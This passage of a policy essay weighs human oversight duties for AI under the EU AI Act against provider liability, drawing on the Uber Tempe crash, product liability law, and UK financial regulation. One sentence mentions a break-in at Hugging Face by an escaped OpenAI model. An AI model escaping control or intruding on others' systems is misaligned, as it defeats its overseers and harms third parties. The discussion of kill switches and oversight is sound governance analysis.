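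Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), which summarises Fink's work, gives the example of civil servants who must answer for AI-assisted decisions but lack the time or understanding to influence them. Fink calls this setting the human up for failure. She also warns against treating the human as an excuse to "dial down other safeguards". In the recruitment case, the provider's risk assessment might list a runaway filter as a hazard and "the overseer will intervene" as the remedy. The remaining risk would then look small on paper, and an automatic cap on rejections would seem an unnecessary expense.

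The Act's wording partly counters the objection that providers can use oversight to replace other safeguards. Article 14(2), reprinted in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), directs oversight in particular at risks that persist "despite the application of other requirements". Those requirements therefore come first, and a provider that cites the overseer as its reason for skipping one has the order wrong. But it is the provider who first estimates how much risk remains.

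### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel to watch the road and the software and take over in an emergency. She had a complete right to stop the software and could have switched it off at once by touching the brake or turning the wheel.

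The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down towards the centre console |
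| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and labelled her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched the label between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Changed the label to "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Changed it to "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determined that a collision was imminent and held back the brakes for one second, without an alert | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
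| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Began to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The software had never labelled her a pedestrian because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road.

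Uber had built in the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The driver was supposed to take over during that second. If a collision could no longer be prevented after the delay with the maximum braking the software was permitted to use, the software would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

Therefore, only a driver who was watching the road, rather than waiting for the alert, had a chance of saving Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop and that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. Vasquez had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and her account had streamed a television show for the whole trip. But her lawyers said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking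 at a work messaging program on another phone, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

Uber's choices had left the car with few other protections. Uber switched off the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking in self-driving mode because Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road, assuming ideal sensors. The emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

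Until autumn 2017, Uber put two employees in each car. It then merged their jobs, which let it run more cars with the same staff. Other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019). Uber had cameras facing its drivers but seldom checked the recordings. Managers knew that drivers used their phones, because they had caught 18 doing so in the eleven months to February 2018 and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had looked at recordings of Vasquez, who had completed the route 73 times. The unit had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan.

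The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed three contributing factors at Uber: weak risk assessment, ineffective supervision of drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that nearly always works. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and the state's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil damages claims.

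The county prosecutor had previously worked with Uber and passed the charging decision to another county. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the office gave no further explanation. The case against Vasquez went back to the first county, where prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", while her lawyer argued that an accident was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car alone.

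Uber faced some consequences. Meyer (2019) reported that it settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme. The state's governor suspended its permission to test there, and the company halted testing on all public roads for nine months.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, because engineers had moved Uber's radars to another frequency. The software no longer delayed braking, and it accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber put a second employee back in the car and installed a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. A new safety department was independent of the developers, and any employee could ask for testing to stop. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

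### What the case shows for each side

The critics can point out that the only person convicted was the employee with the least say over how the car worked. Tempe also seems to illustrate Fink's warning about safeguards, in this case physical ones. Uber had technical reasons for delaying braking and disabling Volvo's system, but in both cases it relied on the driver to intervene instead.

Vasquez is still an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because she had several seconds of real control and did not use them. An attentive driver could have stopped the car that night, but the job itself made lapses likely. The NTSB concluded from decades of research that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that they get worse as failures become rarer. Uber employed 254 drivers in Tempe to do this for hours at a time. Some were bound to look away, and records of phone use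 show that this happened.

Defenders of oversight duties can fairly reply that the Tempe crash illustrates what happens without them, because Arizona had a stop right with hardly any duties attached. When Uber began testing there, the governor's 2015 order required only that someone, inside or outside the car, direct its movement if necessary. Uber did not have to apply for permission or file a safety plan. After the crash, the NTSB recommended that Arizona require testers to submit plans for managing crash risk and inattentive drivers, and that experts review the plans before the state grants a permit.

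The records also had some of the benefits that defenders expect. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault. Without the car's data, the public might never have learned that the software held back the brakes. But the records that exposed Uber's choices also supplied the evidence against Vasquez, and only she was charged.

The case is less encouraging as evidence on deterrence. Uber could probably have changed the radar frequency or kept the second employee before anyone died, but the prospect of liability did not lead it to do so. It acted after a death, a suspension, a settlement and a federal investigation, and nobody can tell from one case which mattered most.

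### Moving the liability

Defenders reply that this objection is about who is held liable and gives no reason to do without a responsible person. Elish would partly agree, since she thinks it reasonable to hold humans accountable because machines cannot answer to society. But she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error rather than the designer's.

Elish also describes a case in which the blame went to the manufacturer. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, which investigators traced to its software. She suggests two reasons why the technicians escaped blame. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already established the fault. The technicians also could tell that the machine had malfunctioned only when patients reported pain.

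The first reason helps the defenders, because it suggests that good records and a proper investigation can move blame to the right party. The second weakens their case, because oversight duties give the overseer an alert, training and written authority to stop the system, which removes the excuse that protected the technicians. According to an article in JOLT Digest, an online law publication at Harvard, a regulator who requires a task people cannot reliably perform is in effect requiring a breach of duty.

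The AI Act fines companies rather than their overseers, as the defenders' reply calls for. But a statute that places liability on the firm can still leave the overseer exposed to prosecution under other laws or to action by an employer. Arizona prosecuted Vasquez under ordinary criminal law, and Uber suspended her and later laid her off.

The reply is weakest when the overseer is a junior employee. Suppose that 19 out of 20 alerts from the recruitment agent are false. An overseer who halts the agent every time will interrupt hiring needlessly 19 times for each real fault, and the manager will hear about every interruption. Although the overseer has real written authority to stop the agent, using it is bad for their career, so someone on a temporary contract may well learn to wait five minutes and see whether the problem goes away.

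*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) recounts that a leaked early draft of the AI Act required measures to ensure that overseers could decline to use a system "without any reason to fear negative consequences". The published proposal dropped this requirement and stressed the user's discretion in organising its own staff. Article 26 of the final Act requires deployers to give overseers authority and support, but it does not restore the leaked wording. A manager who moves an overseer to a worse shift for being overcautious may not have broken that article.

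### When the form displaces the substance

The second objection holds even if every penalty falls on the right company. Ben Green made it about public authorities in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence does not support this. He also thinks the policies do active harm because they "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". An agency that might otherwise have had to defend a flawed algorithm can say that an official reviews every decision, and can blame that official when something goes wrong.

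*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), which quotes Green at length, extends the criticism to the language of AI developers and commentators. It calls such language "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company advertises its environmental virtue and leaves out the inconvenient facts. The paper criticises the phrase "human in the loop", which made sense for remotely operated robots, where signals travel from sensors to a controller and instructions travel back. A system that scores loan applications has no such return path, so the phrase does not describe what the human sees or can change.

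European law has sometimes rewarded humanwashing. Wilson and colleagues point out that the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions offers no protection once a human is involved. A firm may therefore escape the rule by adding a reviewer, even one who changes nothing. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for victims to prove their claims, but it would have excluded some systems in which a human played a role. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that no successor has been proposed.

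Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues as evidence that adding a human can make results worse. On average, humans and AI together performed worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came in decision tasks and in cases where the AI already outperformed the human. This undermines the idea that a reviewer automatically improves decisions. It matters less for stop rights, because a person who adds nothing to routine rankings might still notice that a system has rejected everyone since midnight.

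In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto similarly criticize Article 14. They say it presumes almost superhuman overseers, who monitor, detect, interpret, intervene and decide when to stop. They fear oversight will become an "empty shell" when people watch systems they neither understand nor control.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman's *Working Law* (2016), a study of American civil rights law, describes how symbolic compliance can spread even among well-meaning organisations. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination at work but gave employers little guidance on how to comply. Employers responded with visible structures, such as written policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these to one another as what the law required. Once these structures were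 common, judges began to treat them as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called the result *legal endogeneity*, meaning that the organisations a law regulates come to shape what counts as compliance.

She did not claim that all such structures are shams. A grievance office may resolve grievances or just file them, and a court that checks only whether the office exists cannot tell which it does.

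The AI Act, which Edelman did not write about, leaves similar room for interpretation. It requires systems that people can "effectively" oversee, through measures that are "appropriate and proportionate", and standards bodies and compliance advisers are now working out what that means in practice. The last step in Edelman's sequence, in which judges defer to the resulting paperwork, is still a prediction for the Act because its main duties do not apply until December 2027.

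Uber's test programme shows that a company can have formal safety measures without effective oversight. Uber had a ban on phones, a three-level disciplinary scheme, a training course of at least three weeks and a camera pointed at every driver. A court that checked only whether such measures existed would have found many, whereas the NTSB asked whether anybody watched the recordings.

### Testing the stop and the overseer

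Defenders can answer that regulators should test whether oversight works. An inspector could, unannounced, feed the recruitment agent a batch of dummy applications with a broken date field at two in the morning and count how many it rejects before someone stops it. To check the overseer's authority, the inspector could look up the last ten times an employee stopped the agent and find out what happened to those employees afterwards.

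*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) offers criteria for such a test. The overseer needs causal power over the system, epistemic access (enough understanding of the situation to make an informed decision) and fitting intentions. Green would similarly require agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works, and submit it to public review, before they adopt an algorithm. Wilson and colleagues also tell readers to ask what effect the human has and whether anyone has measured it.

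This reply is correct within its limits, but the law does not yet guarantee what it describes. Providers of recruitment systems assess their own conformity with Article 14. Until late 2027, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, only contracts can settle whether a human fallback is real. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* predicts that the Act's penalties will give firms a strong incentive to comply. Edelman's work suggests that the value of this incentive depends on what the authorities accept as compliance. If they accept an annual certificate from a drill that everyone expected, firms will produce certificates whether or not their oversight works.

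Even an honest test can mislead, because overseers grow more complacent as the system proves reliable. An overseer who expects trouble in the first week of the job may stop the agent in ten seconds, but may take ten minutes after six months without a real fault. Tests therefore have to be repeated and unannounced, as an outside review recommended for Uber's checks on its drivers. Some systems will fail the test however often the firm retrains its staff, because no human could react in time. For these systems, the defenders' own test shows that the stop needs to be automatic.

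A deployer with no influence over the design can discover that the stop function is useless and be unable to fix it. The Act's split of duties makes this worse. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The bias arises among the deployer's staff, but Article 14 places the duty to enable awareness of it on the provider, which may never meet them. An employer that sees its overseers approving everything can retrain them or rotate their shifts. But if the problem is that the screen shows 500 rejections as a single green tick, the employer can only complain to the provider or cancel the contract.

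Uber did not have this problem, because it both developed the driving software and ran the cars. A company that had only bought the cars could have hired the second employee, installed the new camera and set up a safety department, but it could not have removed the braking delay or changed the software to account for people crossing the road.

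## The case for placing records and liability on the provider directly

If logs and liability make a provider careful, lawmakers could require them directly and stop pretending that a person controls a system that acts faster than anyone can react. This third position combines the defenders' account of deterrence with the critics' complaint that an overseer who steps in too late mostly attracts blame.

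### Removing the stop right and keeping the rest

One way to test the position is to imagine the AI Act without its duties to build in a stop and to assign an overseer who may use it, but with every other duty in place. In the case of the recruitment agent that rejected 3,000 people in one night, the agent would still keep its log, and the provider would still have to report serious incidents and could still be fined. The provider would have as much reason as before to test the date field, because neither the chance that someone traces the harm to it nor the sanction it would bear would have changed.

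Without the statute, the people still in the queue do lose something. The agent processes 36,000 applications an hour, so if the fault appears at two in the morning and nobody acts until the office opens, even a late stop would help. An employer can switch off its own software without a statute, but the provider would not have to build a safe stop, and the overseer's written authority and the planning of alerts would be lost too.

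Supporters of direct liability can answer that an automatic cap on rejections would protect the queue of applicants better than any overseer, and they are probably right about the recruitment agent. Removing the overseer matters little when the harm is over in seconds, but it matters a good deal when the harm builds up over hours and no cap is in place.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

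The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, comes close to this position on liability. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, including software, regardless of whether they were careless or whether a human could have intervened. The explanatory recitals in the adopted text, *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), extend this to AI systems used over the cloud and treat a provider under the AI Act as a manufacturer.

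The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so no court has applied them yet. Member states have until 9 December to write them into national law, and until a state does so, victims there generally cannot rely on them against a company. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung*, five days before the deadline, that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. But a substantial modification counts as a new release, even if it comes through an update or the system's continued learning, so many AI products will probably come under the new rules soon.

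The rejected applicants would get nothing from these rules. The Directive compensates people only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used professionally. The recitals state that purely economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. The applicants lost a chance of a job, so they would need a claim under other law, such as discrimination or data protection law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out the same gap for agents that handle money. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. JPMorgan, for example, makes the client bear its agent's losses.

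### Following one harm through the rules

A different accident shows what the Directive can do. Suppose an energy supplier uses an AI agent to charge and discharge the batteries in its customers' homes. The agent goes on sale in early 2027, and an update that spring makes it misread a temperature sensor. The agent overcharges a battery, which catches fire within a minute, burns a customer and destroys her furniture and the only copy of her family photographs. The supplier's overseer opens the alert five minutes later.

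The customer can claim from the company that developed the agent. Agents often run on another company's model, and Nannini and colleagues note that the two companies then have separate duties under the AI Act. If a defect in the model made the agent defective, she can also claim from the model's developer, and she can collect the whole sum from either company. The supplier is liable under the Directive if it puts its own name on the agent, or if it substantially modifies the agent without the developer's consent and puts it back into service, but not merely for using it. If the developer is outside the EU, the importer or the developer's authorised representative is liable as well.

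The overseer owes the claimant nothing under these rules, and the overseer's delay does not reduce the developer's liability to her. Article 13 bars a court from reducing a manufacturer's liability on the ground that a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. The overseer might still have to answer to an employer or a prosecutor.

The claimant has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can rightly expect or that the law requires. The recitals add that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. The claimant does not have the agent's records, but once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court has to keep the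 order proportionate and protect trade secrets. It can also order the developer to present the material in a form she can understand, which matters when a log has several million lines.

Several presumptions then make her task easier:

| What the customer can show | What the court presumes | What part the log plays |
|---|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence | The agent was defective | Withholding the log hurts the developer |
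| The agent breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such damage | The agent was defective | A missing logging function counts as a breach if the law requires one |
| The agent obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The agent was defective | She may not need it |
| The agent was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage | It may establish the defect |
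| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both | A log that nobody can interpret may help her |

The developer may rebut any of these presumptions, and the log may be its best evidence. For example, the log might show that the agent ordered a safe charge and the battery's hardware failed.

A developer that expects such a claim has less to gain from hiding its records, but it could still benefit from keeping them only briefly. The disclosure duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The customer has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and her right normally expires ten years after the product reached the market. By the time she sues, the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may have passed. It is unclear whether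 a court would hold a lawful deletion against the developer, so she might have to rely on the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove. The supplier may also hold the relevant log. If the supplier is not a defendant, national law determines whether she can obtain that log.

The missing-log presumption applies only where a law requires logging, and the AI Act's logging duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest, after the fire. Anyone who wants to rely on records and liability alone should therefore ask for a logging duty that starts sooner, covers more systems and lasts as long as the right to sue.

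The developer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence may suit AI unusually well, because a developer could invoke it for a model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. But the defence depends on what was knowable, so it would fail if better testing would have revealed the fault. Member states may also remove the defence, within limits. The developer cannot argue that the fault arose only after the sale, because it controlled the update.

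### California and the missing European directive

California has taken a smaller step with a law, AB 316, that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under the provision, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists the state's federation of labour unions among the bill's supporters and the California Chamber of Commerce among its opponents.

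AB 316 removes a defense but does not itself make anyone liable. If the owner of the burnt battery sued in negligence, she would still have to show that the developer or the supplier failed to take ordinary care and that this caused the fire. Each could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the failure or that someone else, including the overseer, was at fault. The provision contains no disclosure duty or presumption of defect, so a log with little detail could hurt her case more than it would in Europe. But it isn't limited to physical damage, so the rejected applicants could also use it if another law gave them a claim.

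The European Commission's abandoned AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have covered fault-based claims and helped people whose losses fall outside product liability. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* lists among the directive's main provisions a power for courts to request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, a presumption of causation. The applicants might have used the directive to see the recruitment agent's log. But in February 2025 the Commission announced that it expected to drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reported. It formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

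The dispute has since reopened. In a European Parliament debate in October 2026, Socialists and Greens demanded new liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, answered that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission defended the withdrawal.

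Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that covers testing and development. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed debate to recent incidents with AI agents, including harm before commercial release. The existing rules leave a gap here, because a manufacturer is not liable under the Product Liability Directive if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Hugging Face could not have claimed compensation under the Directive for the break-in by OpenAI's escaped model in any case, because only natural persons have that right.

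### Cars with nobody watching the road

Legislators have developed this position furthest for automated vehicles. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines autonomous travel as travel that no individual is monitoring "with a view to immediate intervention". To be authorised as self-driving, a vehicle must therefore be safe without an alert human at the wheel; otherwise, it needs a driver. Uber's car in Tempe would not have qualified, because Uber relied on Vasquez to watch the road.

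The Act requires each vehicle that the government authorises to have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for keeping the vehicle safe and law-abiding. The entity must be of good repute, financially sound and competent, and a public register records its identity. This puts a responsible party on record before the car goes on the road, although that party will normally be a company rather than a manager.

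Under Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the person in the seat, called the "user-in-charge", commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives itself. This immunity doesn't cover matters such as unpaid tolls or deliberate tampering, and it normally ends if the car has prompted the person to take over and the time allowed has run out. But government rules must aim to make that period long enough for the person to prepare, and to ensure that the car copes safely if the person does nothing. If an authorised car fails to cope safely, the immunity continues for offences that result from that failure. Unlike the American autopilot standard that Elish criticised, the British Act makes the company plan for a person who doesn't respond.

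Individuals at these companies face the heaviest penalties for offences involving information. Ministers can require a company to collect and share data and to nominate a consenting individual to be responsible for the information it provides. A company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety information or withholds information that it must provide. The nominated individual also commits an offence unless he or she took all reasonable precautions, as does any senior manager who consented to the company's offence or connived in it. The maximum prison sentence is five years, or fourteen if someone dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that accurate information would have warned of. A manager deciding whether to leave a bad test result out of a safety file therefore has a personal reason to include it before any crash occurs.

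Nobody can yet tell whether this works. Many requirements of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* depend on further regulations, and a 2024 official print of the Act marks the false-information offence as "prospective", meaning not yet in force.

The Act also keeps a power to stop vehicles, but gives it to people outside the vehicle. The government can suspend an authorisation if a vehicle commits a traffic infraction, or while it investigates a suspected problem. Where a journey has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems. Britain therefore relies on people who can act over minutes or weeks instead of a person who must react within a second or two.

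### Waymo's freeway ban

California used a slower stop power of this kind on 11 November 2026, when its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, from the state's freeways. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the order came after three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were setting up a blockade on Interstate 280. The DMV called the company's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the ban covers both Waymo's commercial service and its driverless testing.

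Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, where the California order did not apply. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*. Its cars continued to run on ordinary streets. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

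The cars had no drivers, so there was no employee in the car to blame, and the dispute was between the regulator and the company, as supporters of direct responsibility want. But the ban came from the DMV's power to stop the cars, not from liability. Waymo pointed out that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, so the construction workers its cars had put at risk would have had little to sue over. The DMV's decision took days, but it was still useful because it applied to every later trip.

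The episode is also a reason not to expect too much precaution from liability. Waymo had already paused freeway driving in several cities in May to improve how its cars handled construction zones, but the DMV said the Burlingame incident happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". Any pressure the company felt from the prospect of liability did not lead to a sufficient fix. The wider pause after the order is more encouraging, though Waymo may have been thinking of regulators elsewhere as much as of lawsuits.

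### Where liability runs out

Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that when harm exceeds a firm's assets, the firm can be made to pay only what it has. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* builds on this result. In the earlier example with good records, the testing was worth buying only if the firm would bear at least €40 million of the sanction. A start-up worth €5 million would skip the testing, however complete its logs or strict the law. This is a serious gap in a position that relies on liability, because small firms can deploy very fast agents.

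The British requirement of good financial standing addresses this problem by keeping financially weak firms off the road. The Product Liability Directive has no equivalent. It allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money. These schemes may pay for the damage, but they don't give companies a reason to be careful before they become insolvent.

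Insurance could cover some claims that would otherwise bankrupt a provider. Insurers began to exclude generative AI from cover in January 2026, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. An exclusion may strengthen deterrence for a rich company, because the company has to pay for its own accidents. But a poor company loses the insurer's money and scrutiny, and it still can't lose more than it owns.

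Andreas Bauer's model in that paper suggests that the damage could outlast the exclusions. It concerns contracts in which a provider promises to pay extra if a failure shows that the human backup it sold was not real. Providers without insurance may be unable to back such promises. If that lasts long enough, courts in the model see no market worth protecting and refuse to enforce the extra payments, even after insurance returns. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, as the paper discloses, calibrated the model rather than estimating it from court decisions, so it is better evidence that such a trap is possible than that one is forming.

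Some harms never lead to a claim. An applicant whom the recruitment agent wrongly rejected will usually assume that someone else was better. Others may suffer a loss too small to justify hiring a lawyer, although the Directive lets a representative sue on behalf of a group. Near misses such as the one at Burlingame leave nobody with damages to claim. The log may record exactly what went wrong in these cases, but someone other than a victim has to read it.

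### What the stop right adds back

Defenders of the stop right can point to these limits in reply. Liability for an accident depends on damage, whereas an inspector can test at any time whether an agent stops when told to. If the agent keeps running, the authority can act before anyone loses a job or a house. It can keep the system off the market even if the firm has no assets to pay damages.

The duty also makes the firm build a way to stop the agent safely, which can be difficult. An agent that halts halfway through a task may leave a battery charging or half of a thousand emails unsent. An automatic cap needs the same mechanism, because software that detects too many rejections must still halt the agent safely. A legislator who replaced the overseer with a cap would therefore have to keep much of the stop duty.

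Defenders can also repeat their point that a firm can't plead that nobody could stop the system if one of its employees could. But that plea is no defense to a claim under the Product Liability Directive, and AB 316 bars a similar one in California, so the argument adds little in those cases. It could still matter where a claimant has to prove fault.

The liability rules themselves give another reason to keep the stop duty. Once the AI Act's requirements apply, a high-risk system without a working stop may breach a mandatory safety requirement. A court would then presume that the product was defective if the requirement was meant to prevent that kind of damage. A burnt customer can show that a stop button did nothing much more easily than she can explain a neural network. Removing the stop duty would deprive her of this way to prove a defect.

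Placing records and liability on the provider leaves open who should use the kill switch. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that American lawmakers who want kill switches have left unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Very fast systems should probably have an automatic trigger for the first seconds, with an operator and a regulator handling what follows. The law can require all of that without excusing the company when a human fails to react in time. Article 13 of the Product Liability Directive already rules out that excuse in claims for compensation, and the British immunity protects the person in the seat from prosecution.

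## Does naming a responsible person change what a firm does?

Defenders of oversight duties expect a firm to be more careful when it has to name a responsible manager. Critics expect the firm to gain another person to blame, and supporters of direct liability doubt that naming someone adds much when the company has to pay anyway. Judging between these views requires examining the manager's behavior and the firm's separately, because a manager who must answer for the recruitment agent may ask for better testing and not get it, or may instead collect assurances that will look good in an inquiry.

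The AI Act's main duties do not yet apply, so the evidence on firms comes from banking and company accounts. The evidence on individuals comes mostly from experiments with people who work with automated aids.

### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Britain responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. It applied to banks from March 2016, fully to insurers from December 2018, and to most other financial firms from December 2019.

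The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains how the regime works. The PRA supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets. One or both must approve each senior manager. Every senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and the firm combines these statements into a map of who is in charge of what. Regulators prescribe some responsibilities, such as outsourcing and whistleblowing, and the firm must assign each one to someone.

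Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to keep their part of the business under control, including when they delegate, and regulators can fine those who do not. The firm must certify every year that other staff who could do serious damage are fit for their jobs. When a senior manager or a certified employee changes firms, the new employer must obtain references covering the previous six years.

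This goes well beyond the AI Act, under which no authority approves a provider's managers and only companies pay the fines. If this approach works in banking, that would be evidence for a stronger duty than the one Europe has adopted for AI.

### What firms and managers report

In early 2020 the PRA sent a survey to 140 firms, and 120 replied. Its evaluation combines their answers with the regulator's own records:

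| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Senior managers who saw better behaviour in the industry | 94% |
| Senior managers who saw better working practices in themselves and close colleagues | 83% |
| Firms reporting better handovers between senior staff | 94% |
| Firms reporting better whistleblowing procedures | 47% |
| Firms that saw more risk aversion in the industry | About half |
| PRA supervisors who said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account | About 70% |
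| Reports from firms that they had disciplined a senior manager, over about 4.5 years | 16 |
| Individuals the PRA had investigated since January 2016 | 26 |

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) advised caution about its own survey of the firms it regulates. Managers who need the PRA's approval to keep their jobs have little reason to tell it that one of its main policies only creates paperwork. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample covers less than 10% of the 1,500 institutions the PRA regulates. That seems a smaller problem, because 120 firms of different sizes and types could tell us a lot if they answered candidly.

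The breakdown of answers is more informative than the headline figure. Firms reported the most improvement in handovers, where most of the improvement comes from having a written list of duties. They reported much less in whistleblowing, where somebody has to act on bad news. Managers also saw more progress in the industry than in their own firms. Some may have been repeating the accepted view, though others said their firms had always stressed individual accountability.

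The firms' records are weaker evidence of a change than their opinions are. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious risk events after which they cut a responsible person's variable pay. Earlier pay rules already required such cuts, and the Prudential Regulation Authority could not confirm that the regime had added anything to the practice. The 16 disciplinary reports covered about 7,850 senior posts, or roughly one report a year for every 2,200 posts. Either senior managers behave extremely well or firms seldom discipline them formally. The regulator called the number of reports modest.

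Employees, who had less reason to flatter the regulator, also noticed some change. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asks employees of its member firms whether their leaders take responsibility, especially if things go wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. But the survey covered more employees over time, and it has no comparison group of firms outside the regime. A researcher could run a better test by comparing banks with the investment firms that the regime did not cover until December 2019.

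Interviews show more of what managers do differently. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* found that senior managers could explain clearly what they were accountable for. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* describes a survey of 60 senior managers at 25 institutions by UK Finance, the banks' trade association. The managers reported more caution at the top, but there was less evidence that other staff were taking more responsibility. If the same held for the recruitment agent, the head of hiring would be more careful, but the people who set up the date field might not be.

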